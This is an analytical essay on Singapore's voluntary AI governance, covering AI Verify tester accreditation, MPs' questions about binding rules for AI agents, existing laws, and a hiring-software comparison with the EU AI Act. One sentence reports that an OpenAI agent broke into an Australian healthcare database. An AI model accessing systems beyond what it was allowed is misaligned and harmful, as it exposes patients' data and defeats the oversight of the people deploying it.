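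The accreditation criteria that the Foundation published before the launch include no test of independence, and Chee mentions none in describing the technical, operational and financial evaluations of the first five firms. Yet Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, the sixth interested firm, said at ATxSummit that accreditation would let testers prove their independence as well as their competence. The Foundation charges no fee, so it has no direct financial reason to approve a weak applicant. But a testing firm whose business depends on the companies it tests has a reason to keep them happy, as financial auditors do. The Foundation's charter also lacks a conflict-of-interest rule, which is a more pressing problem now that Resaro is accredited. Nothing suggests that Resaro got easier treatment, but the Foundation could say who decided on its application.

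Accreditation does less to ensure that tests resemble real use. AI Verify Foundation warns that an assessment doesn't cover differences in deployment, newly emerging risks, connections to other companies' systems, or changes made after the assessment. It adds that accreditation is "not a guarantee" that a system is free of risk. A good tester will ask a hospital how its doctors phrase their questions, but accreditation doesn't show that anyone asked.

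The programme also attaches no consequences to a bad result. For now, the Foundation lets the company that commissioned the test decide whether to accept a risk. Unless another law prevents it, a company that gets a bad report can fix the fault, look for a more lenient tester or release the product as it is. Buyers could refuse software that no accredited firm has tested, and if large banks and hospitals began to do so, their suppliers would have a strong reason to have their software tested.

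## Whether voluntary rules can protect people, and how the EU AI Act compares

According to the Tech for Good Institute, Singapore has no general rule requiring companies to test their AI, although some regulators, procurement rules and contracts require them to show how they have tested it. Outside those settings, a company that ignores the Model AI Governance Frameworks and never installs AI Verify breaks no AI rule, and the frameworks give no right of redress to anyone its system harms. An injured person would need some other claim, such as negligence, in which a court might treat the frameworks as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

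Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, examined official policy in seven countries and the EU as of mid-August 2026. They wrote that Singapore's approach "does not itself create penalties or a general right of redress", but credited it with giving companies practical guidance early and with changing faster than legislation can. They recommended scoring a policy's detail separately from its legal force, because Singapore can do well on detail and badly on legal force. Their method covers only what policies provide on paper, so it can't show whether AI harms more people in Singapore than elsewhere.

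Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 falls between Singapore's approach and the EU's. It has no fines for companies, but it lets the government request information and publicly disclose noncompliance. Singapore's frameworks give IMDA neither power.

Manoj Harjani, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025, thought it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines were enough, given the risks of some AI applications. Harjani was particularly worried about deliberate attacks, such as fooling a self-driving car or a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building.

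### What would trigger binding rules

Members of Parliament from both the governing party and the opposition have asked when the government would go beyond voluntary rules. In October 2025 Andre Low of the opposition Workers' Party asked for the government's specific plan to regulate AI agents, and whether the plan included new legal powers. MDDI (2025) listed laws that already applied and said it was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems", but proposed no new powers over agents.

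On 6 May 2026, two weeks before ATxSummit, Sylvia Lim of the same party asked what would turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not specify what would prompt that change. It replied that agents and their safeguards were still evolving, and that it would watch how each sector used agents, learn from other countries and adjust the framework as necessary.

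The National AI Strategy update that month included a promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Alex Yeo, of the governing party, asked which risk factors or thresholds would count. He also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. On 7 July MDDI gave three factors: how the technology is deployed, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively.

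This has become the ministry's standard answer. In August Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses of agents, and MDDI referred him to the July reply. In September Cassandra Lee asked whether disclosure, which is voluntary under IMDA's new transparency guidelines for chatbots, would become compulsory in sensitive areas such as healthcare and services for children. MDDI repeated the three factors.

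The factors are sensible, but almost any decision would be consistent with them. A bank or hospital can't tell from them how much harm would lead to a binding rule. Yeo got no direct answer about human oversight, and none of the replies included figures on how many companies follow the frameworks, which Parliament would need to judge whether existing measures work. Officials have some reason to avoid a numerical threshold, since one chosen in 2026 might not suit the agents of 2028. They could still set a date for a review and say what evidence they would consider.

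Officials sounded more worried in October. On 2 October, Teo called AI companies' own safeguards insufficient, partly because malicious users can switch to openly available models (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026). Four days later, she said the government was considering further measures (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

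MPs were asking about agents because one of OpenAI's had broken into an Australian healthcare database. On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, told them that existing rules on risk management, oversight and incident reporting already applied, and that the ministry was reviewing how to strengthen them (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). Low had been told about the review in almost exactly the same words a year earlier. The government had published a framework, an update and a testing kit for agents in the meantime, so the review had produced some results, but none of them were binding.

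In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where anyone dealing with an AI agent could check its identity and what it was authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim and told Parliament that "agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports her saying that the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards before assessing whether a national registry was needed. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates finance, is already working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system to check an agent's authority before a transaction and keep a record. A registry would help an injured person find out whose agent caused the harm, but they would still need a legal claim against the agent's owner.

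### The laws Singapore already has

The officials' main reply is that laws not written specifically for AI still apply to companies that use it. In its answer to Yeo, MDDI said that employers who use AI must comply with the coming Workplace Fairness Act, and that police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. In its answer to Low, it also cited the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, companies must also register medical devices that contain AI before anyone uses them, and ordinary tort and contract law applies when AI causes harm.

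Officials say they will fill any gaps they find. In 2024, Parliament passed a law against digitally manipulated content depicting election candidates. In 2025, Parliament made it easier to prosecute people who use AI to create certain wholly synthetic images. Another 2025 law created a right to sue over "inauthentic material abuse", which covers AI-generated material, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Victims of some AI harms therefore have redress, and Prabhakar and colleagues were right to say only that the frameworks create no *general* right to it.

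Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, defended Singapore's voluntary, industry-partnered model in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, published by the Tech for Good Institute in August 2026. Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery company, founded the institute in 2021, according to the institute's website, and provided its seed funding, according to the Asian Development Bank's profile *Tech for Good Institute*. Grab will run robots in the Punggol testbed and has an interest in how Singapore regulates AI. The article carries a notice that the views are Lim's alone, and its argument deserves an answer regardless of who funded the institute.

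He argues that Singapore has three layers of protection: laws that regulators enforce, quick new laws for specific harms, and testing that lets companies prove what they have done. As evidence of enforcement, he cites penalties of S$1 million over a data breach at SingHealth, a public healthcare group, and S$27.45 million that MAS collected from nine financial institutions in July 2025. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the authorities ordered Meta to act against impersonation scams in September 2025, and issued three more directives to Meta, Apple and Google by early 2026. Parliament also passed the election deepfake law quickly, in about five weeks.

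These examples are good evidence that Singapore will act against large companies, but weaker evidence that it will protect people from decisions made with AI. The SingHealth case concerned stolen patient records, and the MAS penalties concerned money-laundering controls. Lim How Khang himself observes that the system moves fastest on the harms citizens can see most easily, such as scams and election deepfakes. If a biased program ranks a job applicant last, the applicant sees only a rejection letter. If nobody notices the harm, nobody complains, and officials may conclude that existing measures are adequate.

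He also concedes that the governance model has trouble with failures in an underlying AI model and with attacks from abroad, because there may be no company or sector regulator in Singapore that is clearly responsible. Harjani has a similar worry. A law modelled on the EU's might not stop a foreign attacker either, but it could require companies to make their systems harder to attack.

### Whether voluntary schemes harden

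Officials also argue that a voluntary scheme can be the first stage of a binding one. MDDI told Yeo that sector-specific guidelines may not require compliance at first but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. Lim How Khang adds that voluntary standards could become requirements in practice if government buyers, insurers and business customers insist on them.

Labels for AI products are one test of whether voluntary rules can protect people. In June 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps* (Goh, 2026) reported that Singapore would begin with a voluntary roll-out and discuss the idea with its ASEAN neighbours. Singapore's cybersecurity label for smart devices is an encouraging precedent. It launched as a voluntary scheme in October 2020, and since April 2021 Wi-Fi routers have had to meet its lowest level before they can be sold. But routers were an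 easy case, because a regulator can check a fixed list of security features. Officials would find it harder to write a minimum standard for an app whose behaviour depends on what its users ask.

In a LinkedIn post on 17 September, Teo compared AI to civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover aircraft, airports and airspace. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote (Lee Li Ying, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Airlines can't opt out of maintenance rules, so if Teo meant the comparison seriously, she expects binding rules for at least some AI. She said safeguards would need more research and testing first, and gave no date.

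### One hiring system under two sets of rules

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and the software scores people over 50 lower than equally qualified younger people. Nobody intended this. A 54-year-old woman applies and the chain rejects her.

In Singapore, no AI rule requires the chain or the software's vendor to run a fairness test, although a contract between them could. From the end of 2027, the Workplace Fairness Act should give her some protection. It covers every stage of employment, including recruitment, and bars employers from acting against a job-seeker because of a protected characteristic such as age, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The manpower ministry (MOM) says the government will be able to issue directions and seek financial penalties. The second part of the Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, creates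 a civil claim for discrimination (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

She would have to start with an internal grievance process and then try mediation. If that failed, a tribunal could hear claims of up to S$250,000, according to HRD's *Singapore has just crossed a threshold it can't uncross*. This right is substantial and new in Singapore, but it may be poorly suited to cases involving biased software. If the program isn't given her age but marks her down for having graduated in the 1990s, a tribunal would have to decide whether the chain rejected her *because of* her age. She would also need to suspect that software was involved.

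The EU AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and will impose duties on both the vendor and the employer. The vendor must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, make human oversight possible and monitor performance after the sale. Its data duties include checking for biases that could lead to discrimination, so it would have to look for the age problem before selling the software. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

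Vendors of hiring software do their own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets these requirements, and no outside body has to approve the result. A Singaporean vendor that runs AI Verify on its own product does something similar. But the EU vendor must also sign a formal declaration, enter the system in a public database and keep its documents for the authorities, who can demand to see them and order the product off the market. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A Singaporean vendor that skips the test faces no penalty under the frameworks.

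The rejected applicant could complain to the national authority that supervises the AI Act and ask the employer to explain what part the software played in its decision. The Act creates no claim for damages, so she would have to seek compensation under older equality laws. In the EU, these also cover indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. They suit her case better than a ban on decisions based on age, because she wouldn't have to show that any person or program had used her age.

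For this applicant, the AI Act mainly adds requirements to check for the bias before she applies and to tell her that software helped judge her. Singapore could require both for hiring without adopting the rest of the Act. A Singaporean vendor that sells the same software in Europe will have to do the bias check anyway.

### Which EU duties apply now

The hiring duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and Mondaq reported. The law firm COBALT noted that the transparency duties kept their original date. The main dates are now as follows.

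| Applies from | Duties | What the omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices | Added two bans, from 2 December 2026 |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | Left the date alone |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | Gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including hiring and credit scoring | Moved the date from 2 August 2026 |
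| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | Moved the date from 2 August 2027 |

For now, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on existing laws, just as Singapore's officials say their own citizens can. The AI Act already bans software that infers a candidate's emotions in an interview, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU's data protection law has also restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018, and when it allows such decisions, it usually gives people a right to human review. That is close to the requirement Yeo asked MDDI about.

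The EU's reasons for the delay support part of Singapore's case. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. IMDA had warned in 2023 that tools and standards needed to be ready before regulation could work. But the EU postponed the Act's duties to a fixed date, so a vendor knows what it will have to do and by when. The EU has already moved that date by 16 months, however, and could move it again.

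The EU also depends on industry. A vendor that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, and company experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write them. The EU also has voluntary codes of practice for general-purpose models and for marking AI-generated content. Critics of industry influence in Singapore could therefore make much the same complaint about the EU. But a company that rejects an EU code must still meet the underlying legal duty in another way, whereas a company that rejects Singapore's frameworks often has no AI-specific duty.

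The omnibus also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Neither the AI Office nor the national authorities have an enforcement record on hiring systems, because the duties covering those systems don't apply yet. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act and the EU's hiring duties should both take effect around the end of 2027, so evidence about which protects applicants better is unlikely before 2028.
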